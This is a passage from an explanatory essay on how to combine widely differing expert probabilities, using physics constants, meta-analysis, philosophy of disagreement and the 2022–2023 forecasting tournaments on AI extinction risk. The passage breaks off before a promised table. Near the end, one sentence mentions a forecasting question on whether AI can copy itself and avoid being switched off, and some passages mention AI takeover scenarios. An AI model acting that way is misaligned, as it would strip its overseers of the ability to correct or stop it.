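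Committees that review all the measurements of a constant also publish recommended values, with error bars that are supposed to account for every source of error. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft from the US Climate Change Science Program, points out that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the error bars on the recommended speed of light did not contain today's best value. A single miss would mean little, since these were one-standard-deviation bars, which should miss about a third of the time, but misses over so many years suggest that errors in each recommended value were carried into the next.

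In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, the statistician Youden reports that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors. He thought the stated errors had as little to do with the real ones as "the neatness of the laboratory".

Measurements of the gravitational constant still disagree by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) lists 16 measurements whose spread is 4.2 times their typical stated uncertainty. Researchers have found some of the missing errors. In 1999, a team at Huazhong University of Science and Technology published a value of 6.6699 ± 0.0007 (× 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²). The team had not corrected for the air that its metal weights displaced, or for uneven density inside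 the weights. The corrected value in 2005 was 6.6723, a change of more than three times the stated uncertainty. Metrologists call errors of this kind "dark uncertainty" because they show up only when someone compares independent results.

Comparing results can't reveal an error that everyone shares. *Escape from Zanzibar* discusses speed-of-light measurements made between 1935 and 1941 that agreed on a value 17 km/s too low. A listener who widens ranges only when experts disagree would not have widened the ranges for these measurements.

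### Multiplying the stated errors

The physicist Raymond Birge proposed multiplying everyone's stated error by the same factor, just large enough to make the results consistent. The Particle Data Group, which publishes the standard averages in particle physics, routinely does this. If expert j's central estimate is xⱼ, with standard deviation σⱼ, the scale factor is

S = √[ Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ],

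where wⱼ = 1/σⱼ² and x̄ is the average of the estimates with those weights. If the stated errors are right, S is usually close to 1. For the 16 measurements of the gravitational constant it is 3.6.

With two experts, the formula reduces to the gap between their central dates divided by √(σ₁² + σ₂²). C's and D's central dates are 20 years apart and their standard deviations are 1.22 and 6.08 years, so S = 20/6.20, or about 3.2. Widening each expert's interval by a factor of 3.2 makes C's run from 2023 to 2037 and D's from 2018 to 2082. The ranges now overlap, but they include several years that have already passed.

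The combined forecast is less convincing. The scale factor widens the interval around the weighted average but doesn't move the average. C still gets 96% of the weight because of C's stated precision, so the centre stays at 2030.8 and the 90% interval becomes 2024–2037. D's original interval lies entirely outside that range. Anyone who thinks C was overconfident should presumably give C less weight, but multiplying everyone's error by the same number leaves the weights unchanged.

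Merkatas and colleagues raise the related objection that the factor widens the error bars of every measurement equally, including measurements near the consensus. They also criticise the committee that recommends values for physical constants, which in 2014 chose a factor large enough to bring every measurement of the gravitational constant within twice its enlarged uncertainty of the consensus. Even when 16 measurements all have correct error bars, there is a 53% chance that at least one falls outside that limit, so the rule often widens the errors more than it should.

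### Adding a hidden error

Medical researchers more often use a random-effects model, which adds an error instead of multiplying. Applied to forecasts, it assumes that

xⱼ = θ + λⱼ + εⱼ.

Here θ is the true date, εⱼ is the error that expert j's range allows for, and λⱼ is a hidden error. The hidden errors average zero across all the experts one might have asked, and their standard deviation is τ. For two experts, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, give the usual estimate as

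τ² = [(x₁ − x₂)² − σ₁² − σ₂²] / 2,

or zero if this is negative. The formula takes the squared gap, subtracts the part that the stated errors would explain, and splits the rest equally between the experts. For C and D it gives (400 − 1.5 − 37.0)/2 = 180.8, so τ is about 13 years.

This is much larger than either expert's stated error, so it nearly cancels C's advantage. C's total standard deviation rises from 1.2 to 13.5 years and D's from 6.1 to 14.8. C's share of the weight falls to 54%, the centre moves to 2039, and the 90% interval is 2023 to mid-2055. The two ways of widening give centres eight years apart.

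The same calculation is possible for A and B if both ranges are 90% intervals for a common target, such as the figure a named panel would give after a year's study. In log odds, the hidden error has a standard deviation of about 3.2. The resulting distribution is centred on 9.1%, the same as the logarithmic pool, with a 90% interval from 0.2% to 81%. Its mean, which sets the price of a single bet, is 21%, because the spread is so lopsided in percentage points. So a listener who averages log odds but is very unsure of the result should more than double the 9.1% figure.

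### Why two experts are too few

With two experts, the estimate of the spread, τ, depends on a single difference. If the true τ were 13 years, the estimates of two experts like C and D would still be close enough for the formula to give zero about a quarter of the time. They could also be much further apart by chance. A 90% confidence interval for τ, based on the 20-year gap, runs from 6 to about 225 years.

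Friede and colleagues found the same problem in medicine. They combined five pairs of trials of treatments for rare diseases. They had reason to suspect real differences between the trials in each pair, but the estimate of τ was zero for four of the five. In simulations with 25 patients per trial, the estimate was zero 29% of the time even when the true differences were large.

Ignoring the uncertainty about τ makes the combined interval too narrow. The standard correction, the Hartung–Knapp method, replaces the normal curve with a t-distribution, which has much fatter tails when there are few studies. With only two studies, the correction usually makes the interval far too wide. In one of the five cases, two trials of a drug to prevent rejection after liver transplants had each found a significant effect. The corrected interval for the combined odds ratio ran from 0 to 129, where 1 means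 no effect, so it was consistent with the drug helping or harming. For C and D, the corrected interval is 1976–2102.

Friede and colleagues recommend a Bayesian compromise, in which the analyst gives τ a prior distribution before looking at the gap. This produces usable intervals, but with two experts the prior strongly influences the answer, as the table shows.

Edgington's method avoids estimating τ. In *Edgington's Combination Method for Two-Study Meta-Analysis*, Pawel, Fontana and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,226 pairs of medical studies, and its intervals always contained both studies' estimates. Applied to forecasts, the method adds the two experts' probabilities that AI will have arrived by a given date. Its 90% interval starts when the sum reaches 0.316 and ends when it reaches 1.684, which makes it the middle 68% of the linear pool. The interval widens when the experts disagree,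 but the 90% guarantee holds only if their errors are independent and their stated ranges are correct, and the ranges C and D gave are probably incorrect.

| Method for C and D | Centre | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, no widening | 2031 | 2029–2033 |
| Scale factor | 2031 | 2024–2037 |
| Random effects, τ taken as exactly 13 years | 2039 | 2023–2055 |
| Random effects, Hartung–Knapp correction | 2039 | 1976–2102 |
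| Random effects, prior median for τ of 3 years | about 2037 | 2028–2048 |
| Random effects, prior median for τ of 13 years | about 2039 | 2016–2063 |
| Edgington's method | 2033 | 2029–2053 |

The German Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which supplied those 1,226 pairs, often faces this problem because more than half of its meta-analyses contain only two studies. When the two studies conflict badly, it usually publishes no combined figure and instead shows both results and discusses them in words.

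### Widening by a field's past errors

A listener can also ignore the gap between C and D and ask how wrong similar forecasts have been. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a formula for this, which assumes that the real standard deviation is t times the stated one, where t is at least 1 and follows half of a normal curve that peaks at 1. The width of that curve, u, is estimated from past errors in the field. It is about 1 for physical and environmental measurements and about 3 for projections of population and energy use. If the stated standard deviation were right, the truth would be more than two standard deviations from the estimate 5% of the time. Under the formula, the truth is that far from the estimate about 25% of the time when u is 1 and nearly half the time when u is 3.

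An interval based on a normal curve would have to be nearly twice as wide in the first case and almost four times as wide in the second to contain the truth 90% of the time. Doubling the widths is just enough to make C's and D's intervals overlap. If AI forecasts are as bad as energy projections, C's 90% interval should be about 2022–2038 and D's about 2012–2088.

This method would widen the ranges even if C and D agreed, so it also allows for errors they share. But someone has to choose the comparison. The energy figure comes from nearly 400 projections of US demand in 1990, made three to seven years ahead. Demand for a fuel changes slowly, and nobody can say whether AI dates are easier or harder to forecast.

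### Keeping every probability

All of these methods produce a single distribution. Philosophers have also proposed pooling opinions into a set of probabilities. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a family of such rules, and Lee Elkin and Gregory Wheeler recommended sets of probabilities in 2018 for disagreements between equally good judges. In the simplest version, A's 1% and B's 50% become the interval from 1% to 50%, with no weights assigned to the values inside it. If A's and B's own ranges are also sets of this kind, the combined interval runs from 0.5% to 70%.

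The rule has several properties that no averaging rule can combine:

- If A and B split their figures by cause, the interval for a catastrophe is still 1–50%, because it depends only on what each says about a catastrophe.
- If everyone agrees, the interval shrinks to their common figure.
- Updating before or after pooling makes no difference. After an incident that multiplies everyone's odds by four, the interval is 3.9–80% either way.
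- An expert who says 0% moves the lower end to zero but can't veto the outcome, because the upper end stays at 50%.

The theorems showing that an averaging rule can't have both the first and third of these properties assume that the result is a single probability, so they don't apply when the result is a set of probabilities.

A set of probabilities can also preserve agreements that averaging loses. Suppose A and B both think that an AI catastrophe and a severe natural pandemic are independent. A gives them probabilities of 1% and 10%, and B gives them 50% and 30%. Averaging these in a linear pool gives 25.5% and 20%, so if the events were independent, the chance of both would be 5.1%. But the pool gives 7.6% for both, the average of A's 0.1% and B's 15%. This higher figure implies that each disaster makes the other more likely, which neither expert believes. A set containing only A's and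 B's probabilities avoids this problem, but adding the weighted averages between them reintroduces it.

People object that one extreme expert can determine an endpoint of the interval. A thousand experts who agree with A and one who agrees with B produce the same interval as A and B alone. The middle 90% of answers in the AI Impacts survey ran from 0% to 70%, so the full set would cover most of the scale. Defenders reply that the listener should first decide whose opinion belongs in the set, or drop the most extreme answers. Either would help, but both again require the listener to decide which experts to trust. Dropping extremes based on how few experts hold them also amounts to weighting the experts, which the set was meant to avoid.

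A second objection is that new evidence may not narrow the interval. The incident that moved it from 1–50% to 3.9–80% widened it from 49 percentage points to 76. On the log-odds scale, the width never changes as long as A and B agree on what the evidence means. Defenders can answer that strong evidence still brings the two ends together in percentage terms. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 1,000 turns 1–50% into 91–99.9%, and evidence that divides them by four turns it into 0.25–20%. This reply fails for someone who starts with the whole range from 0% to 100%, because no finite evidence moves either end, so they can never learn anything about the question from evidence. The set therefore has to exclude some possibilities at the start.

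Learning something new can even turn an exact probability into a range, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a listener puts the probability that a laboratory has already built a dangerous system at 1–50%. A friend who knows the truth tosses a fair coin out of the listener's sight, then reports only whether the statements "the coin landed heads" and "the system exists" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. Before the report, the listener's probability for heads is exactly 50%. If the statements match, the coin landed heads if and only if the system exists, so the probability of heads becomes 1–50%. If they don't match, it becomes 50–99%.

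Each new range makes sense on its own, since it would be odd to be surer about the coin than about the system when knowing one would now tell you the other. But the listener knows in advance that either report will make the coin's result less certain, and so might prefer not to hear it. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject sets of probabilities, while others accept it as a drawback of admitting that the evidence doesn't support an exact figure.

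### Showing the experts side by side

Granger Morgan, who has run many formal interviews with experts, prefers not to pool their estimates when they disagree sharply. In a study published in 1995, he and David Keith spent a day with each of 16 climate scientists and recorded their probability distributions for several quantities, including climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Most of the scientists were broadly in line with the range of 1.5–4.5 °C that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) then gave. One put climate sensitivity between 0.06 and 1.0 °C, a range that barely overlapped with the others'.

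Morgan and Keith published the 16 distributions side by side and warned that combining them might be wrong, because the disagreement is itself information about the state of the science. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, a 1990 book by Morgan and Henrion advises running the whole analysis separately with each expert's distribution instead. An analyst can then see whether the disagreement affects the decision, and whether some option does reasonably well whichever expert is right. For A and B, that means working out the best policy at 1% and at 50%. If the same policy is best at both, the conflict doesn't matter for that choice.

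Hammitt and Shlyakhter also combined the scientists' climate distributions. One Bayesian method multiplied the curves and put all the probability between 0.7 and 1.0 °C, the only range that all the scientists considered possible. This result was due to a single scientist, without whom the same method gave a 98% interval of 1.6–2.8 °C, narrower than most of the individual forecasts. The linear pool put most of its probability between 1 and 5 °C, with a small second peak near 0.5 °C. Giving every distribution longer tails before multiplying also greatly reduced the lone scientist's influence.

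In 2021 the IPCC gave a very likely range of 2–5 °C, so the lone scientist now looks badly wrong. A reader in 1995 could have seen from the side-by-side chart that one person disagreed with nearly everyone. The multiplied result would have hidden this disagreement behind a confident but mistaken answer. The chart is less help to someone who must choose a single policy when the experts' figures point to different ones, so Hammitt and Shlyakhter think a combined distribution is still useful.

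### The case against any number

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that governments should not use these figures, even when they are presented side by side. They say a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and an expert's number can't provide one unless the expert can explain where it came from. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results.

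An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no such reference class for extinction by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Another way to estimate a probability is to derive it from an accepted theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size and frequency. Nobody has an equivalent theory for AI.

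That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of debate.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record does not justify trusting someone's judgment of very small risks, because no record is enough to tell whether they exaggerate them. They compare a perfect forecaster with an otherwise equally good one who never gives a probability below 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

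Those numbers depend on the design of the test. The two forecasters answer different questions, most of which are not about rare events, so random differences between the questions obscure the effect. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 questions would be enough with the log score. If all the events had true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. And if one forecaster gave 1% to each of 300 unrelated events while another gave one in a million, and none happened, the record would favour the second by 20 to 1. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore detectable in principle, but it is hard to find hundreds of resolved questions that resemble extinction by AI, which is again the problem of the missing reference class.

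Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the log score, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is infinite, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end. Someone who finds 0.01% and 1% equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 0.505%, which is about 50 times the lower figure. But the mean is also the right probability to use when pricing a bet, so the rule has not distorted the estimate. The mean looks inflated only to a reader who expected the typical figure.

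They think averaging the estimates does not make them reliable, because the forecasters may share the same biases. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, says more bluntly that averaging turns many baseless numbers into one baseless number. That follows if the numbers contain no information, but both pieces show only that nobody can measure how much information they contain.

Harford argues that even an accurate forecast can be useless. He takes an example from Kees van der Heijden's book on scenario planning, in which a large mainframe maker carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the company had not considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, people could have a correct P(doom) and still not know what to guard against. Harford doubts that swapping such estimates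 is a good way to begin serious conversations about regulating AI and preventing a disaster.

This is a good objection to giving only a total. When A and B split their figures by cause, B gave 45% to human misuse and 5% to an AI takeover, which is much more useful to a government deciding what to do. The objection is weaker against using a probability to decide how much a given precaution is worth, because by then the government has already chosen what to guard against.

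A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another problem, which is that AI risk has no natural baseline without precautions. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it, and then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. AI is different because making a system do what people want is part of making a good product. An expert may give a low figure because they expect developers to work hard on safety, and a politician may then cite that figure as a reason not to pursue safety work. Experts can reduce the confusion by stating which precautions they assume, as in the Delphi study, but they would still have to decide which ordinary engineering counts as a precaution.

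### Whether a choice implies a probability

The usual answer to people who refuse to give a number is that their choices imply one anyway. Suppose a safety programme costs $5 billion and would cut the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. If that probability is 5%, the programme lowers it to 4.5%, which saves $5 billion on average, so the programme is worth its price at any probability above 5%. A government that funds it therefore acts as if the probability were at least 5%, and one that doesn't acts as if it were at most 5%.

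But a single choice implies only that the government's probability is above or below some threshold. If the programme cost $500 million, the threshold would be 0.5%, and a government could fund it without deciding whether A or B is right. At $5 billion, the threshold would fall between the two experts' estimates, and the government could no longer stay neutral.

The choice depends on more than the probability. Someone who thinks the programme would cut the risk by only a hundredth must put the probability above 50% to think it worth $5 billion. Someone who thinks it would do harm will reject it at any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor take this view of restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk. Their opposition therefore doesn't commit them to a low probability of catastrophe, and the usual answer doesn't apply to them.

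Narayanan and Kapoor do rely on a different judgment. Their claim that restrictions would increase the risk has no reference class or accepted theory behind it either, and another reader objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways". The reader agreed with their recommendation of policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted policies that also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for a government deciding who should bear the consequences of a mistake, but it doesn't help estimate how likely the mistake is.

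If someone can rank every possible bet and does so consistently, only one probability fits all of their rankings. People who use sets of probabilities don't accept that they must be able to rank every bet. If a ticket pays $100 after a catastrophe, someone using the interval from 1% to 50% would buy it for less than $1, sell it for more than $50, and feel free to do neither at prices in between.

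That freedom can lead a person to pass up a certain profit, as the philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010. Suppose someone offers the ticket for $20, and then a second ticket, which pays $100 if there is no catastrophe, for $70. A person with the 1–50% interval may turn down both, even though together they cost $90 and are certain to pay $100. Anyone with a single probability would buy at least one, because the first is worth buying above 20% and the second below 30%. Defenders of sets reply that a person who knows both offers are coming can plan to accept both, and misses the $10 profit only by judging each offer separately.

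Governments seldom know what choices they will face, and for them turning down an option has consequences too. If they do nothing about AI for ten years because the evidence supports no exact figure, the result is the same as if they had judged the risk too small to act on.

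## Whether well-informed people can reasonably disagree this much

How a listener should treat A's 1% and B's 50% depends partly on why they differ. If each has evidence that the other lacks, combining their figures lets the listener use both sets of evidence. An average is harder to interpret if they have seen the same evidence and differ only in their priors or their reasoning. Suppose A started at 0.25% and B at 20%, and evidence that quadrupled the odds then moved them to 1% and 50%. Averaging their log odds gives 9.1%, which is where someone who started at about 2.5% would end up after seeing the same evidence. The evidence gives no reason to prefer that starting point to A's or B's. And if either of them made a mistake, averaging only partly reduces its effect on the result.

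### Aumann's theorem

In 1976, the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same prior, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. The result holds even if the two people have different evidence and neither reveals it.

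Suppose Ann and Ben want to know whether a four-sided die landed on 1 or 4. Ann learns whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is a 4. Each knows what kind of clue the other has. The die shows 1, so Ann says 50%, and Ben, who can rule out only the 4, says 33%.

Ben learns nothing from Ann's 50%, because she would have said the same about a high number. Ben's 33% rules out 4, but Ann already knew the number wasn't 4, so she repeats her 50%. Ben can now tell that the number is 1 or 2, because if it were high, Ann would know from his 33% that it was 3 and would say 0%. He therefore moves to 50%.

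The proof uses the set of cases still possible given what is common knowledge, which at the end of the example are cases 1 and 2. If Ann would say p whichever clue she had received within that set, the average probability of the event across the set is p. If Ben would say q whichever clue he had received within it, the same average is q, so p and q are equal.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* mentions doubts about whether Aumann's agreement theorem applies to real disputes, since people may not share a prior and it is hard to make everyone's honest probabilities common knowledge. The theorem also requires each person to know that the other is rational. AI experts who have argued in public for years know each other's positions fairly well, and they still disagree. So they probably have different priors, doubt each other's rationality, or state figures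 that differ from what they believe, though the theorem can't show which.

### How far apart private evidence can take two people

Experts with a common prior can still disagree if they haven't shared their information. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory Predictions*, describe such experts as sharing a worldview but not their information, so they would agree if they pooled what they know. Even without pooling, large gaps between them should be rare.

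Suppose two well-informed people, L and H, are both calibrated and forecast an event on each of many occasions. They clash when L gives the event a probability of at most *a* and H gives it at least 1 − *b*.

- **Clashes where the event happens.** When L says a or less, the event happens at most a fraction a of the time. These clashes therefore have a probability of at most a.
- **Clashes where it doesn't happen.** When H says 1 − b or more, the event fails to happen at most a fraction b of the time. These clashes have a probability of at most b.

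Every clash is of one kind or the other, so the chance of a clash is at most a + b. If LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's 95% are treated as answers to the same question, a is 0.01% and b is 5%, so the chance is at most about 5%.

For A and B the limit is 1% + 50% = 51%, which hardly constrains them. For example, B might know almost nothing and always say 50%, while A usually finds out the answer. The limit is tighter if their common prior was low. Calibrated forecasts must average out to the prior, so if the prior was 10%, B can say 50% or more at most 20% of the time. B is wrong in at most half of those cases, which contributes 10% instead of 50%, so the limit falls to 1% + 10% = 11%.

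Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, consider a gap of at least 1 − δ, whichever of the two people gives the low figure. A version of the argument above limits its probability to 2δ. They show that the probability can reach

2δ / (1 + δ)

for any δ below ½, and that it can't go higher if each person has only two possible figures. Burdzy and Pal prove the same limit for any number of possible figures. The gap between 0.01% and 95% has a δ of 5.01%, so the limit is 9.5%. It is nearly twice the earlier 5% because either person may now be the low one. Once the gap is 50 percentage points or less, there is no limit at all. If one person always says 50% and the other always knows the answer, they are 50 points apart every time. A and B are 49 points apart.

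Like the earlier limit on disjoint intervals, these limits apply only if someone picked the two people before hearing their forecasts. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, work out what changes when they are the highest and lowest of n experts. If the gap is g, which must be more than one half, the limit becomes

n(1 − g) / (2 − g),

or 100% if that is smaller. For a gap as wide as LeCun's and Yudkowsky's, the limit is 9.5% for two experts, 48% for ten and 95% for twenty. From 21 experts on, such a gap could appear every time.

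An example from Burdzy and Pitman makes such wide disagreement less surprising. Someone picks a random point on a daisy whose centre covers half its area and whose 20 equal petals cover the rest. Each petal has an observer whose only information is a "yes" if the point is in the centre or on that petal, and a "no" otherwise. The centre is 20 times as large as a petal, so an observer who gets a "yes" is 95% sure that the point is in the centre. An observer who gets a "no" knows that it isn't. Whenever the point lands on a petal, which happens half the time, one observer says 95% and the other 19 say 0%, even though all 20 are perfectly calibrated.

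LeCun and Yudkowsky are near opposite ends of a field of thousands, so the gap between their estimates is not by itself evidence that their priors differ. But the limits on disagreement are for the most extreme possible patterns of private evidence. Real experts share so much of their evidence that their disagreements should rarely come close to those limits.

### What equals should do when they disagree

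Philosophers have mostly discussed people who do share their evidence. They call two people epistemic peers if both have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Elkin and Pettigrew describe an example by David Christensen, in which five friends split a restaurant bill evenly after adding a 20% tip. One works out in his head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. Christensen thinks both should lose confidence and consider the two answers equally likely.

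This is the conciliatory view, which depends on a rule that people must explain a disagreement without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Without that rule, the friend who got $43 could argue that the answer is $43, so the other friend must have made a mistake, and anyone could dismiss a peer this way. Adam Elga goes further and says that peers should give each other's judgment exactly the same weight as their own. He thinks it absurd to treat the disagreement itself as evidence that you are the better judge.

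Giving A and B equal weight can produce either 25.5% or 9.1%, depending on the rule used, and Elkin and Pettigrew say it is unclear whether defenders of the equal weight view would accept any rule that weights them equally. Christensen's rule is also harder to follow here than in the restaurant, where the friends can set aside one sum and still know how good each of them is at arithmetic. If A and B set aside everything they dispute about AI, including which kinds of argument deserve trust, they have little left to judge each other by. Track records don't help much either, since more accurate forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk.

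In 2005, Thomas Kelly defended a steadfast view, which says that someone who judged the evidence correctly may keep their opinion after learning that an equally good judge disagrees. He argued that the disagreement adds two facts to the evidence, one for each person's judgment, and that these cancel, leaving the original evidence. The difficulty is that both people think they judged it correctly. Kelly later accepted that the two facts don't always cancel, and that the right response depends on the total evidence. For example, if ten careful friends separately calculated that each person's share of a restaurant bill was $45, the one who got $43 should probably give way.

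Jennifer Lackey's example supports standing firm in some cases. If her colleague Harry denies that 2 + 2 equals 4, Lackey should stay as sure of the sum as before and conclude that Harry isn't her peer, at least that day. A could dismiss B's 50% in the same way only if A's confidence were as well founded as Lackey's, and nobody has evidence that good about the long-term effects of AI.

A third position is that A and B could both be right to believe what they do. Permissivists hold that some evidence allows more than one credence in some claims, while other philosophers hold that evidence never allows more than one. The statistician L. J. Savage wrote in 1954 that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ in their confidence. But someone could accept that the evidence on AI allows both 1% and 2% without accepting that it also allows 50%. Whether A and B can both be right to believe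 what they do depends on how wide a range the evidence allows, and the general arguments for permissivism don't settle that.

Permissivism also makes experts less useful to other people. Sinan Dogramaci and Sophie Horowitz defend the stricter view on the grounds that if everyone who reasons well reaches the same conclusion, people can rely on each other's testimony and divide up the work. If reasonable people can reach different conclusions, a listener who hears "50%" from B also has to ask what assumptions B started from. Even if A and B may each keep their own figure, a listener with no opinion still has to find one.

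### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether people would change their minds about AI if they had time and a reason to listen. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams from June to October 2022, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuading others and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI. Catastrophe means, as in LEAP, that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

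| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters about extinction this century was not about whether powerful AI would arrive by 2070. Timing might have been the main dispute, because the experts' odds of extinction were 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only eight times for 2100. In a survey that tested this after the tournament, participants made forecasts on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the world as profoundly, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and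 the experts' from 2% to 6%, which closed only about a sixth of the gap in log odds. Extending the deadline for extinction to 2200 as well gave medians of 3% and 7%, which closed about 60% of the gap.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say that if participants were Bayesians carefully weighing weak evidence about the distant future, it would be puzzling that so few changed their minds. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they think, and do so more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

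Ordinary short-run forecasts combined with extreme long-run ones have a more charitable explanation, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people should forecast that way. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain this way, but it shows a misjudgment of people, not necessarily of AI.

Another result suggests that the participants' priors differed. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. A general expectation that the world is fragile would raise all three estimates, as would a habit of giving high figures for unlikely events, but private evidence about AI would not raise anyone's estimate for nuclear war.

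The debate itself may also have been poor. Participants who commented on the announcement said that such complicated questions were hard to discuss in written threads, where replies could take more than a week. One suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Others wondered whether many participants had ever encountered the main arguments for AI risk.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned people

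The institute tried again in April and May 2023, bringing 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people into much closer contact. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The project team found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then through a wider search.

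Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view and look for questions that might change their minds. Their main task was to forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

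| | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The two groups' ranges did not overlap at the start or at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4, an AI model released that spring. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations in other fields, in which about 34% reported changing their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. By that standard, the small shifts in the AI debate are normal.

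Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the disagreement, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found an exception. The concerned group opened its case by claiming that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, but the sceptics left this claim out of their summary of the concerned position.

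Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants and researchers considered about 250 ideas for short-term questions. One of the best was whether an evaluator would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of participants from opposite sides.

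The groups were much closer on the distant future. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. For a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the death of half of humanity or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Those odds differ by a factor of only 1.6, compared with about 210 for an existential catastrophe by 2100.

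The question now had a longer deadline and a broader outcome, so not all of this convergence is about timing. A third question helps to separate the two changes, because it broadens the outcome without extending the deadline. The sceptics gave a 1% chance, and the concerned group 32%, that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period starting before 2100. The odds still differ by a factor of 47, so most of the gap remains. The sides also differed on when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Since both expect very capable AI this century, they mostly disagree about what happens after it arrives.

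Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

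Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with history needs a longer argument than someone predicting more of the same, so the difference may come from the position rather than the person. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade good forecasters is strong evidence against it. The sceptics' arguments were little more persuasive, though. The concerned group's median fell by only five points, and half of those who moved gave reasons unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

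Both groups thought they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers became more or less worried over time. That is sensible if the peers would have good reasons for changing their minds. It also means that neither group's figures are 11 independent judgments.

### What the arguments themselves disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong look for the source of the disagreement in eight years of interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They then used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic arguments and identify the root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled all the others.

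For existential risk, this produced 87 optimistic conclusions, 106 pessimistic ones and 12,761 root disagreements between pairs of arguments. The table compares what the arguments contain with the points on which they disagree.

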